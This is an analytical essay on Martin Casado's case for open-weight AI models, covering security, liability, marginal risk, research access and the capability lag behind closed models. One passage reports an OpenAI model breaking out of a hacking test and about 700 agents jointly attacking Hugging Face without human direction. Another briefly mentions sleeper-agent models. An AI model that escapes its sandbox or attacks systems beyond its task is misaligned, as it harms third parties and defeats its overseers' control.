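# Martin Casado's case for open-weight AI models

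## Who Martin Casado is and what he defends

Martin Casado is a computer scientist and a general partner at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Since late 2023 he has argued in public for open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. He wants the law to punish people who misuse these models and largely leave their developers alone. His critics tend to agree that open models are useful, but they worry that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, so they want safety duties to apply before release.

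In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, and the Trump administration and Congress began to argue over how to respond. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban on open weights but asked for mandatory safety testing of all models, open or closed, before release. Casado had already fought SB 1047, a California bill that included testing requirements, and Brice (2024) described him as particularly forceful among the investors who opposed it.

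### From networks to venture capital

According to USENIX's *Martin Casado* (2016), a conference biography, Casado started out at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where he worked on large simulations for the Department of Defense, and then moved to networking and cybersecurity work with the intelligence community. The biography credits those years with inspiring his research at Stanford, where he created software-defined networking. In a conventional network, every switch and router carries its own control logic, and an engineer who wants to change how traffic flows has to configure those devices. Casado's approach moves the control logic into separate software that directs many devices at once.

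Darrow (2016) reported in *VMware Exec Martin Casado Joins Andreessen Horowitz* that his company, Nicira, grew out of his dissertation and that he founded it with his doctoral advisors, Nick McKeown and Scott Shenker. Andreessen (2016), in *Martin Casado*, recalled meeting him in 2009 and wrote that a16z became Nicira's first institutional investor. VMware, a large maker of data-centre software, bought Nicira in 2012 for $1.26 billion. Casado ran VMware's networking and security business before joining a16z as a partner in February 2016. By 2025 he was leading its $1.25 billion infrastructure fund, according to 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025). Infrastructure here means the tools that other software companies build on: databases, developer tools and, increasingly, AI models.

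### AI as ordinary software

The fullest record of Casado's thinking is a long conversation with the podcaster Nathan Labenz in June 2024, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*. Labenz asked what rules AI needs. Casado answered that nobody has a usable definition of AI, so the question "reduces to regulating software", which governments have done for decades in cars, aircraft and medical devices. He said he was not a libertarian and did not object to those rules. He objected to regulating the underlying technique, which he compared to regulating databases.

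Casado argues mostly from precedent, and many of his precedents come from his own career. At Livermore he heard officials worry that Saddam Hussein would get hold of PlayStations and use them to simulate nuclear weapons. He thinks the officials misunderstood what a simulation can do. His favourite example is the internet. Worms knocked out computers, including some in hospitals, and the United States found that the more it relied on networks, the more exposed it became. Engineers even feared that machines across the network would all back off at the first sign of trouble, then retry together and crash the network. After years of debate, he says, the country chose to regulate industries and applications and left the technology open. In his view, AI had given less cause for alarm than the internet had, so anyone who wants special rules for it should first show that it is "paradigmatically different".

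Before the AI debate, Casado (2017) was already complaining in his talk *Taking the 'Cyber' Out of Cybersecurity* that nearly every discussion of security repeated the same warnings of impending disaster, even though the industry had become fairly good at its job.

Labenz reasonably objected that engineers write conventional software, but they train models and find out afterwards what they can do, sometimes once customers already have them. Casado replied that nobody understood the internet in advance either. That only partly answers the objection, because not knowing how people will use a protocol is different from not knowing what the protocol does. His example of the network-wide collapse is better, because the machines themselves might have behaved in a way that nobody designed, and engineers dealt with it without a licensing regime.

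His 2024 view also rested on a forecast of steady progress with no step change. He thought AI agents would develop like self-driving cars, quickly reaching 80% of the task and then working slowly through the exceptions. Two years later, in *OpenRouter & Stripe*, Casado (2026) wrote that he had never seen anything in his career like the previous 24 months. He meant the value that companies had created, not a change in the nature of computing, so he did not contradict his earlier view. His remark that AI offered no examples of harm on the scale of the early internet applies to mid-2024 and needs rechecking against later evidence.

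### What a developer gives away

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A comparatively small program loads the weights and does the arithmetic. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. Customers send text and get text back, and the developer can log their requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer, or change the model at any time.

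The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights as files. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without asking permission or sending data to the developer. They can also inspect its internal workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually for a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to teach it the hospital's own terminology, but the same process could let a criminal remove the model's refusals.

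They can also sell access to it. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overloaded its computers. The company still planned to publish the weights within days, and other organisations could then host the model on their own machines. A closed developer in the same position can only ration access or find more computers.

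A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them, because deleting the files from its own site does not remove the copies other people have downloaded. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot disable a copy if someone breaks the terms, and often has no way to find out. Amodei made a related point in July 2026 when he wrote that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to open-weight models or to monitor how people use them. Casado could fairly answer that the same is true of any program people download, and that open-source developers have accepted this for decades. The disagreement is over how much damage a copy of a model can do.

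"Open source" is, or should be, a stricter term than "open weights". In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture to a Harvard course on AI safety, Lambert (2026) reserves it for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate the model as well as use it. Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia qualify. The better-known open families, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Kimi, are only open-weight. Some developers fall in between. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly distinguishes the code that runs a model from the code used to build it.

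In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) think even this is too coarse. They divide an AI system into seven components, including computing power, data, source code, weights and the people who do the work, and argue that a developer can open or close each to a different degree. They trace the simple split between open and closed to traditional software, where openness mostly meant access to source code. They also note that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing.

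Casado does so too, like much of the industry, and it matters for his argument. When he argues that openness makes AI safer, he describes people reading code line by line, but weights have no lines to read. When Labenz raised the danger of hidden malicious behaviour in a downloaded model, Casado compared the model to a binary, a compiled program whose behaviour nobody can reliably determine by inspection, and said that users already cope with those. An open-weight model is much more like a binary than like readable code, so it lacks a good part of the safety benefit that Casado attributes to openness.

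### The money

Casado has a financial stake in this market. In the 2024 interview, he said that a16z probably had the largest portfolio of AI companies anywhere. Its best-documented holding that bears directly on open models is OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models through a single connection. Casado wrote that a16z "jumped at the chance" to make the seed investment and then invested again in the next round.

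On 19 August 2026 OpenRouter (2026) announced that it was joining the payments company Stripe. It said it offered more than 400 models, served over 10 million developers and companies, and processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word). The companies did not disclose the price. *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026) put it above $7 billion, months after a funding round that reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion. Other outlets reported $7.5 billion and more than $8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026).

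Dotan (2026) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado* that the investment returned more than fifty times its cost in two years. SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, another of Casado's investments, the same week. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* values the two deals together at over $8 billion to a16z.

It is less obvious whether this interest gives Casado a reason to favor open models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Stripe reportedly finalizes deal to buy AI model router OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter lets customers switch from OpenAI or Anthropic to a cheaper open-weight model without rewriting code, and it keeps about 5% of what they spend. It earns the same share whether the model is open or closed. The business does need many competing suppliers, because customers have little reason to pay a router to choose between two. Open weights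 help by adding models and letting many hosts compete to serve each one. But Casado also told Labenz that he would be "delighted" to invest in the new superintelligence company of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, so he is not committed only to open developers.

The return a16z made on OpenRouter came over two years, so the firm invested around 2024. Casado had already made his case to the Senate by then, so his argument cannot have come from that investment.

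Casado's financial interest does not determine whether his argument is sound. Likewise, Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and would gain from limits on free rivals, but that does not refute their safety concerns. Casado's interest is a good reason to look for outside evidence when he reports what startups need, because he sees their business from the inside and has a financial stake in the answer.

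### The Senate statement

Casado first set out the whole case on 6 December 2023, in written testimony for one of the AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened to inform possible legislation. The day's subject was risk, alignment and "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, listed the greatest technological risks of the AI era as the fear of doomsday itself, the prohibition of open-source AI, and rules that would weaken the United States.

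He makes four main claims for openness and against heavy regulation:

- Open systems are more secure, because a worldwide community finds and repairs flaws that would sit unnoticed in a closed product.
- Open models keep a few large corporations from controlling AI, and burdensome rules would hand those corporations that control.
- University researchers cannot afford to train large models themselves, so without open ones they would drop out of the field.
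- The United States leads China because its technology sector has been free to experiment, and licensing or enforced restraint would put the lead at risk.

The first claim comes with a false remark that the industry had recently "solved" the problem of explaining what goes on inside a model.

The four claims do not all depend on the same kind of openness. Published weights are enough for a university group that wants to study or adapt a large model, and for a startup that wants an alternative to buying from a large company. The security claim, as he words it, requires readable code. The China claim concerns regulation in general and has little to do with openness, so a closed American lab could make it just as well.

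The statement also contains little evidence. Casado criticizes those who predict catastrophe for offering "minimal or no data", but he cites no studies and gives no figures himself. He does not identify any proposal that would have prohibited open-source AI, and comes closest when he refers to calls for industry restraint and licensing. A short statement to senators does not need as much evidence as a research paper, but most of the support for his case has to come from what he said later and from evidence that other people gathered.

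### Later interventions

Casado told Labenz in 2024 that once the regulatory fight was over he would be happy never to say another word about it. He has kept talking. His main appearances since the Senate statement are these:

- 5 March 2024: a public conversation with Senator Todd Young about the Insight Forums and American research, which a16z published as *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*.
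- 28 June 2024: the interview with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution.
- July 2024: an article in The Economist with Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.
- 10 December 2024: a conference discussion with the Berkeley researcher Dawn Song, where, Brice reported, he said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation.
- 14 December 2024: an article in Fortune, which a16z reposted as *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Here he asks lawmakers to hold off on new kinds of rules until research establishes AI's "marginal risk", by which he means a new class of risk that existing policy cannot handle.
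- 28 July 2025: the 20VC podcast, with a segment on open source as a "national security weapon" that America was losing.
- 15 August 2025: Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, a podcast on Washington's turn from pausing AI to winning a race.
- July 2026: online posts, in the month of the dispute over Kimi K3.

His firm, a16z, campaigns separately. Others there published a policy paper on open-source AI in April 2026, and in July the firm signed Microsoft's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to The State of AI, the other signatories included Nvidia, Meta and the French model developer Mistral. Casado wrote neither text, though both overlap with his views.

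## Does openness make AI safer or easier to misuse?

Casado took his security argument from open-source software. In his Senate statement, he compared openness to peer review, saying that "thousands, if not millions, of eyes" go over each line of code, so people find flaws quickly and fix them. He added that this scrutiny makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

The history of software mostly supports him. Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, recalls that opponents of free software in the 1980s thought companies had to hide their code to keep computers safe. They lost that argument, and the open-source system GNU/Linux now runs most of the internet. But publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it carefully. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes how Anthropic's closed model Mythos found vulnerabilities in open-source software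 that had gone unreported for decades, even though anyone could inspect the code.

Models raise a harder problem, because researchers don't know what most of the numbers in their weights do.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes one of the better attempts to find out what happens inside a model. In late 2024, many models answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Researchers at the independent lab Transluce studied the error in a small version of Meta's Llama. They had already recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside the model, and had trained a second model to summarise the results in English. When Llama gave the wrong answer, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date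 or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, Llama got the answer right.

Outsiders could do this because Meta had published the weights, which supports Casado's case. But explaining a single arithmetic mistake took considerable ingenuity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, praised the demonstration but noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program.

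### The "black box" claim

Advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, because nobody can fully explain how they reach their conclusions. In his 2023 Senate statement, Casado falsely claimed that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had made the same claim a month earlier in an open letter to President Biden. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The firm later repeated the claim in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, a submission to a UK House of Lords inquiry.

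Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside models, replied that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". In *Lies and deception*, Lovely also quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Carmack then said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. According to Lovely, he still had it pinned to his Twitter timeline several months later. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that, as far as its authors know, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected the record with either government.

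Casado had just praised the inspection of readable code, and he needed the false sentence to argue that the same inspection would work on a model. Without it, his argument covers only the ordinary software around the model.

By June 2024, Casado was defending openness from the opposite premise, comparing models to compiled programs. This argument is much better, but it doesn't fit well with the first one. If users have to accept that they can't tell what a model will do by examining it, then having many people inspect the weights won't make it secure.

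### What outsiders can still do

A more modest version of the inspection argument still holds, one that doesn't require anyone to read a model line by line. In a July 2026 industry letter, a16z and the other signatories wrote that open weights let a broad community "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

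Researchers who have a model's weights can do more than those who can only query it on a company's server. The Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) cites work by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that auditors with access to a model's inner workings can mount stronger attacks on it, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list further benefits of open models. Companies regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat experiments on them. Closed models' safety filters also block some legitimate research, such as simulations of online behavior, which have to include abusive language. And if everyone builds on the same few models, everyone shares the same weaknesses. In 2018 two flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, created risks across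 much of the computing world because so many machines used Intel or ARM processors. Open models are easier to vary, which may reduce that danger.

The 25 authors also point out that weights alone don't allow every kind of inspection. A researcher who wants to know where a model's bias came from needs the training data as well.

Outsiders can also fine-tune a safer copy of a flawed model, but attackers will keep using the original. Attackers have the same access as auditors, so deciding whether openness makes AI safer requires considering misuse as well as the benefits of inspection.

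### Punishing the criminal

Casado thinks the law should deal with misuse by targeting the person who commits it. Labenz tested GPT-4 before its release and found that it could carry out convincing spear phishing, in which a scammer tailors messages to one victim. On The Cognitive Revolution, he asked Casado whether Meta would bear any responsibility if it released an open model that could do the same and a criminal used it to hurt people.

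Casado said developers should not be liable for misuse of their models unless they purposely trained them for malicious use. His precedents are computer security tools such as Nmap, which scans networks, and Metasploit, which exploits the weaknesses that such scans find. Both help attackers as well as defenders, and their release caused long arguments. In the end, he said, "we just decided that it's actually the criminals using them" who should face the law. Defenders came to rely on such tools, and security companies such as Tenable grew out of them. He considers his rule stricter than the old one, since people could once publish a tool made purely for breaking into computers without being liable for what others did with it.

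His other precedent is the early internet worms, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine.

Nmap and Metasploit are good precedents for a tool that a person has to operate. Labenz then asked about AI calling agents, which phone strangers and hold whole conversations to achieve the customer's goal. He asked whether the provider shares the blame if a customer tells an agent to scam or threaten somebody. Casado asked why the telephone company shouldn't share it too. Labenz answered that one has to draw the line somewhere, and that a company selling an autonomous service should make sure it refuses "egregiously criminal requests".

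Labenz wanted every provider to block obvious crimes. "I think that's totally fair", Casado said, but he conceded only that the law could act against a company that has done nearly all the work of a crime for its customers and whose service is used mainly for crime. Such a rule would not affect most calling agents.

Even Labenz's broader duty would be hard to apply to open weights, because nobody can refuse a criminal who runs the model on a private machine. Companies that host open models for others are an intermediate case, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them on monitoring.

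Labenz also asked about sleeper agents, Anthropic's name for models trained to hide malicious behaviour. Casado suggested treating them like any other suspect download, by getting software from a trusted distributor such as Apple's App Store. This is sensible advice, but it relies on a gatekeeper to check products before the public gets them. Casado accepts such checks from a private company but objects when a government requires them.

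### Marginal risk

Casado tells a story to show how readily people blame AI for things criminals could already do. While he was travelling in Japan, his parents called him. Someone who sounded like him had phoned them to say he was in prison, and his father was on his way out of the door with $10,000. Casado wrote on Twitter that AI was to blame, but the police told him that they knew the gang and that the caller was a person muffling his voice.

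The general form of this point is marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. If an open model explains something about a virus that is already on Wikipedia, its release has added very little. They set out six steps for assessing a particular misuse. Phishing shows how the steps work:

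1. Describe the threat, including who the attacker is. Here a small gang uses an open model to write personal messages that trick people into giving up their bank passwords.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Gangs already write these messages by hand, and many people fall for them.
3. List the defences already in place. Email services and operating systems filter suspicious messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them.
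4. Look for evidence of added risk. The number that matters is how many more people lose money because the gang has the model. The comparison should include closed models, and Labenz says GPT-4 went on writing such messages for several versions after its launch.
5. Ask how easily people can defend themselves against whatever is new. Email services can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of open models, and banks can ask for a second proof of identity.
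6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumes that filters keep up and that writing messages was never the gang's main difficulty. If a model can hold thousands of tailored conversations at once, the analysis needs redoing.

In early 2024, open models probably added little to the risk of phishing. The authors applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. A 2023 study of spear phishing, for instance, described the threat but didn't account for existing defences or show any added risk. The authors noted that this didn't make the studies wrong.

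Casado (2024), in his Fortune article *a16z partner Martin Casado*, credits the idea of marginal risk to leading academics but counts only new classes of risk. A technology that makes an old crime ten times more common has a large marginal risk under the academic definition, but may have none under Casado's because the crime isn't new.

People have used Photoshop for years to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models still posed considerable marginal risk, because people with no expertise could now make such images of a specific person. They cited several real incidents and thought defence would be difficult, since some of the models could run on a phone. Ten months later Casado wrote that discussion of AI's marginal risks was still "very much based on research questions and hypotheticals", although their paper, the source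 of his central idea, had already reported real cases of this harm.

Some of his other examples were stronger. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. People also feared a wave of deepfakes before the 2024 presidential election, but he could find no meaningful example of deepfakes changing the result. Anyone who wants to restrict open models because of a forecast should have to explain why it is more reliable than those earlier ones.

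### What a release cannot undo

Judging releases by marginal risk can miss risk that builds up over many releases, because each developer compares its new model with what people can already download. If ten releases in a row each made some attack 7% more likely to succeed, none would look alarming, but together they would nearly double the success rate. This baseline can't go back down, because nobody can recall the earlier models.

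Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it fell short of o3, OpenAI's closed model, and might add only marginally to the biological capabilities of existing open models. The test was serious and gave OpenAI a reasonable basis for releasing the model. But the next developer can now count gpt-oss among the existing open models when it measures how much risk its own model adds.

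After releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer recall the model, keep its safeguards in place or watch how people use it. The rest of the misuse case follows from these limits, which Kapoor and colleagues accept. The developer therefore has to prevent misuse before release or rely on others to prevent it afterwards.

Lawrence Lessig made the best-known version of this case in July 2024, in the companion to Casado and Stoica's article in The Economist. Lessig, a Harvard law professor, is an awkward opponent for them because he founded Creative Commons and once sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation. He argued that the analogy with open-source software is too simple and that the benefits of open weights must be weighed against the risk of misuse. "At some point, that risk is clearly too great", he wrote, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should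 be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024).

*Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig* (Pedro, 2024), a reader's summary, describes Lessig's proposal that developers should freely share a model's source code, its training data and the code that runs it, but put significant restrictions on the weights. The best-known open developers do nearly the reverse, leaving outsiders, as Siegel complains, with "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain".

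Casado's peer-review argument fits Lessig's proposal better than it fits current practice, because code and data are the parts people can read. But most people who had the code and data still couldn't afford to train the model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig compared open weights to "a bomb that you're making available for free", and said nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb. He also granted that 2024's models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and that open models may be the only way for poorer countries to get AI.

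The bomb comparison is not very good, because defenders use hacking tools to find and repair weak points in their own networks, and nobody can use a bomb to do that for a city. Casado, who has worked on nuclear weapons, told Labenz that he would support controls on any single mechanism with "massive destructive power", and that biology might contain one because organisms replicate. He saw no sign of one in computer systems. He and Lessig disagree about whether a model could be too dangerous to publish, though both accept that some things are.

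### Has anyone demonstrated a new danger?

Casado wanted evidence that AI differs in kind from earlier software before accepting special rules for it. In 2024 he said that software that could break into a machine, search it and decide what to do next was still "science fiction", because humans did the thinking in nearly all attacks.

That is no longer true. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in an incident discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had joined the attack. No human told them to do it, and unlike an internet worm, which repeats what its author wrote, they worked out an attack for themselves. On cyber capability, the incident comes very close to meeting Casado's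 condition and may meet it outright.

It also exposes a gap in his liability rule, because there was no criminal to punish. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. If a hobbyist had caused the same damage by carelessly running an open model, the victims could have sued, but the hobbyist probably couldn't have compensated them.

However, all of this happened with a closed model under its developer's supervision, and Mythos is closed too. These cases support the July industry letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe. They are not direct evidence of what criminals have done with open models, but they do show what open models may be able to do once they catch up.

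The best evidence on open models comes from Moonshot, which introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still more than twice the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3, unveiled three months earlier.

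K3.1 Pro is a responsible release compared with the unfiltered version, but it gives attackers a much more capable model to download than Moonshot's previous open model. Its size offers some protection. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is far too big for a home computer, though a well-funded gang could rent the machines to run it. Test scores also don't measure how many people are harmed, and a model that scores high can help defenders find their own flaws first.

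Removing material from training is a better safeguard for an open model than teaching it to refuse. A model trained to refuse keeps the ability, whereas someone who wants to restore missing knowledge has to supply it again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without text that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the models resisted extensive attempts to teach it back to them. But the models could still use such information when somebody included it in a prompt.

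Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model differs from K3 mainly in its later training, which included far more practice across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets much better at working with software in general will tend to get better at hacking too.

Moonshot's decision was voluntary, and Casado told Labenz that companies should adopt whatever safety policies they like. But Moonshot has shown that the developer of an open model can measure a dangerous ability before release and act on the result, which makes it harder to argue that such testing is an impossible burden.

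The public evidence on biology is much weaker. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet to someone seeking information for a biological attack. They added that a lack of information may not be what stops such people. Models have improved greatly since then, and Willison records that Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights warned of biological as well as cyber attacks. But nobody has publicly shown that an open model has helped anyone carry out a biological attack.

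Casado's condition is therefore nearly met for hacking but not for biology. It is also riskier to apply to open models than to closed ones, because people will already have copies of an open model by the time someone demonstrates that it is dangerous. But closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, so a demonstration on one gives governments some months' notice of what to test for in later open models.

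## Startups, universities and competition with China

The leading AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Hardly any startups and no ordinary university departments can pay that. If every developer kept its weights private, these groups would depend on what a few large companies chose to sell them. Casado argues that open weights free them from this dependence. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, a startup can skip the most expensive step and spend its money on fine-tuning the model for its own customers.

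Coding tools are the clearest case. When the startup Cognition released its coding model SWE-1.5, it said it had used "a strong open-source model as the base", and a developer reportedly got the model to name GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu. *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* explains that companies of this size can't afford to train a model from scratch, so they spend their resources on further training with their own users' data. Cursor, one of Casado's investments, has since built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

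Somebody still has to pay for the original model and keep giving it away, and some developers have begun to attach conditions. Lambert notes that Kimi K3's licence requires companies selling access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot above a $20 million revenue threshold. This won't affect a new startup, though it may become a problem if the company succeeds.

Running a model also costs money. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), computing costs were the most commonly named problem with open models, cited by 27%. Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. The best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top score on a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a whole server scored ten points below it. A poorly funded laboratory can therefore run a useful model,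 but usually not the best one.

### What researchers do with the weights

Casado told the Senate that academics would be shut out of the field without open models. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025) by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET examined more than 250 publications that needed a model's weights and more than 130 that used closed models. Researchers who needed the weights did things like fine-tuning models and examining their internals, while those using closed models did almost nothing except send prompts and study the replies.

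CSET picked the first group because it needed weights, so these numbers don't measure how much of all research needs them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) comes closer. Among scientific papers that used a single family of language models, the share using an open-weight family reached 44.0% in 2026. Chinese models drove the recent growth, while use of Meta's Llama and France's Mistral fell. After statistical adjustment, the share using Chinese open models was 37.1% among papers with Chinese affiliations and 9.2% among papers with no visible link to China. Including other open models raises the latter share to about 28%, so most researchers outside China who use a single family still choose a closed one.

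Safety research depends more heavily on open weights. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings from papers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It separates out interventional findings, in which researchers change something and see what happens, as Transluce did in its work on 9.11 and 9.9. For closed models, the share of such findings is close to zero. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some work on interpreting and aligning models needs direct access to their parameters.

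A developer can also change a closed model in the middle of a study. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore advises researchers to use open weights whenever they can, and says reviewers may reject papers that rely on closed models without justifying and limiting their conclusions.

This is probably the best-supported part of Casado's case, but it doesn't show that every new model has to be open. A rule covering only the most capable new releases would leave researchers with all the older models, which much of this work can use. But people who study dangerous abilities need models that have them. A closed company could give selected academics deeper access, though it would then be choosing who examines its models.

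### The perverse economy of scale

Casado also thinks leading developers will find it hard to stay ahead. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that AI has a "perverse economy of scale", in which the leader has to pay more and more to keep its lead while also helping its rivals catch up. In a business with network effects, such as a social network, the leader tends to pull away instead, because each new user makes the product more valuable and adds almost nothing to the leader's costs.

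He gave two reasons. The first is that a developer may need ten times the computing power to get the same improvement again. The second is what he loosely called distillation, in which followers can use the leader's model to write training data for their own, "or whatever tricks that they do". He compared the companies to the runners in Zeno's paradox, where the one behind keeps closing the gap but never catches up.

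As a simplified example of the first reason, suppose that a model's capability equals the base-10 logarithm of its developer's total spending to date, so that each tenfold increase adds one point.

| | Leader's total | Follower's total | Gap in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 billion | $100 million | 1.00 |
| Each adds $1 billion | $2 billion | $1.1 billion | 0.26 |
| Leader adds $9 billion, follower adds $1 billion | $10 billion | $1.1 billion | 0.96 |

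When both companies spend the same amount, the case Casado had in mind, the gap shrinks by about three quarters. Labenz accepted the arithmetic but doubted that the two would keep spending equally. If a leader's model became good enough to do a knowledge worker's job, it could bring in far more money than the followers could raise. Labenz called this a "continental divide". In the last row, which illustrates this scenario, the leader adds nine times as much as the follower and keeps nearly all of its lead. The gap in this calculation depends only on the ratio of total spending, so the leader stays a full point ahead as long as it has spent ten times as much as the follower.

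Distillation would again help the follower. If learning from the leader's outputs made each of the follower's new dollars as effective as five, its $1.1 billion would be equivalent to $5.1 billion, and the gap in the last row would fall from 0.96 to 0.29. The figure of five is invented, but the example shows why Casado puts so much weight on copying. Without copying, Labenz's objection is very strong.

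Casado called it "a great point" and said it would be great if it happened. He thought it would take a sudden jump in generality that nobody had seen. Later, on The a16z Show, he raised a similar possibility himself, saying that the leading labs "may consume the entire application layer" if they can raise three times more money than all the companies built on top of them.

### Four months behind

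The leading AI companies did bring in a lot of money. SaaStr, a site for software founders and investors, reported in 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in four months. If Labenz's argument is right, the gap should be widening.

Open models have so far stayed close to closed ones. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that they were about 4.4 months behind. It used METR's measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, that length was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the research group Epoch AI gives a similar figure, an average lag of four months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research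 Priorities* (2026) also gives a lag of several months.

This is good evidence for Casado's comparison to runners, but it doesn't show which of his two reasons matters more, and it covers only models that companies have released. Mozilla also found that the length of tasks that open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, which is better than Casado predicted. However, Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and the gap reopens whenever a closed lab releases a new model.

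Results also vary widely by task around the average. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in a public contest for building web pages. On professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led it by 92 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. A startup that builds websites may therefore not need a closed model, while a law firm might be happy to pay for one.

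### The one-dollar bet

In the same 2024 interview, Casado offered to bet a dollar that in two years there would be no clear leader with 80% of the market. He and Labenz never settled the terms, but the two years ended in June 2026.

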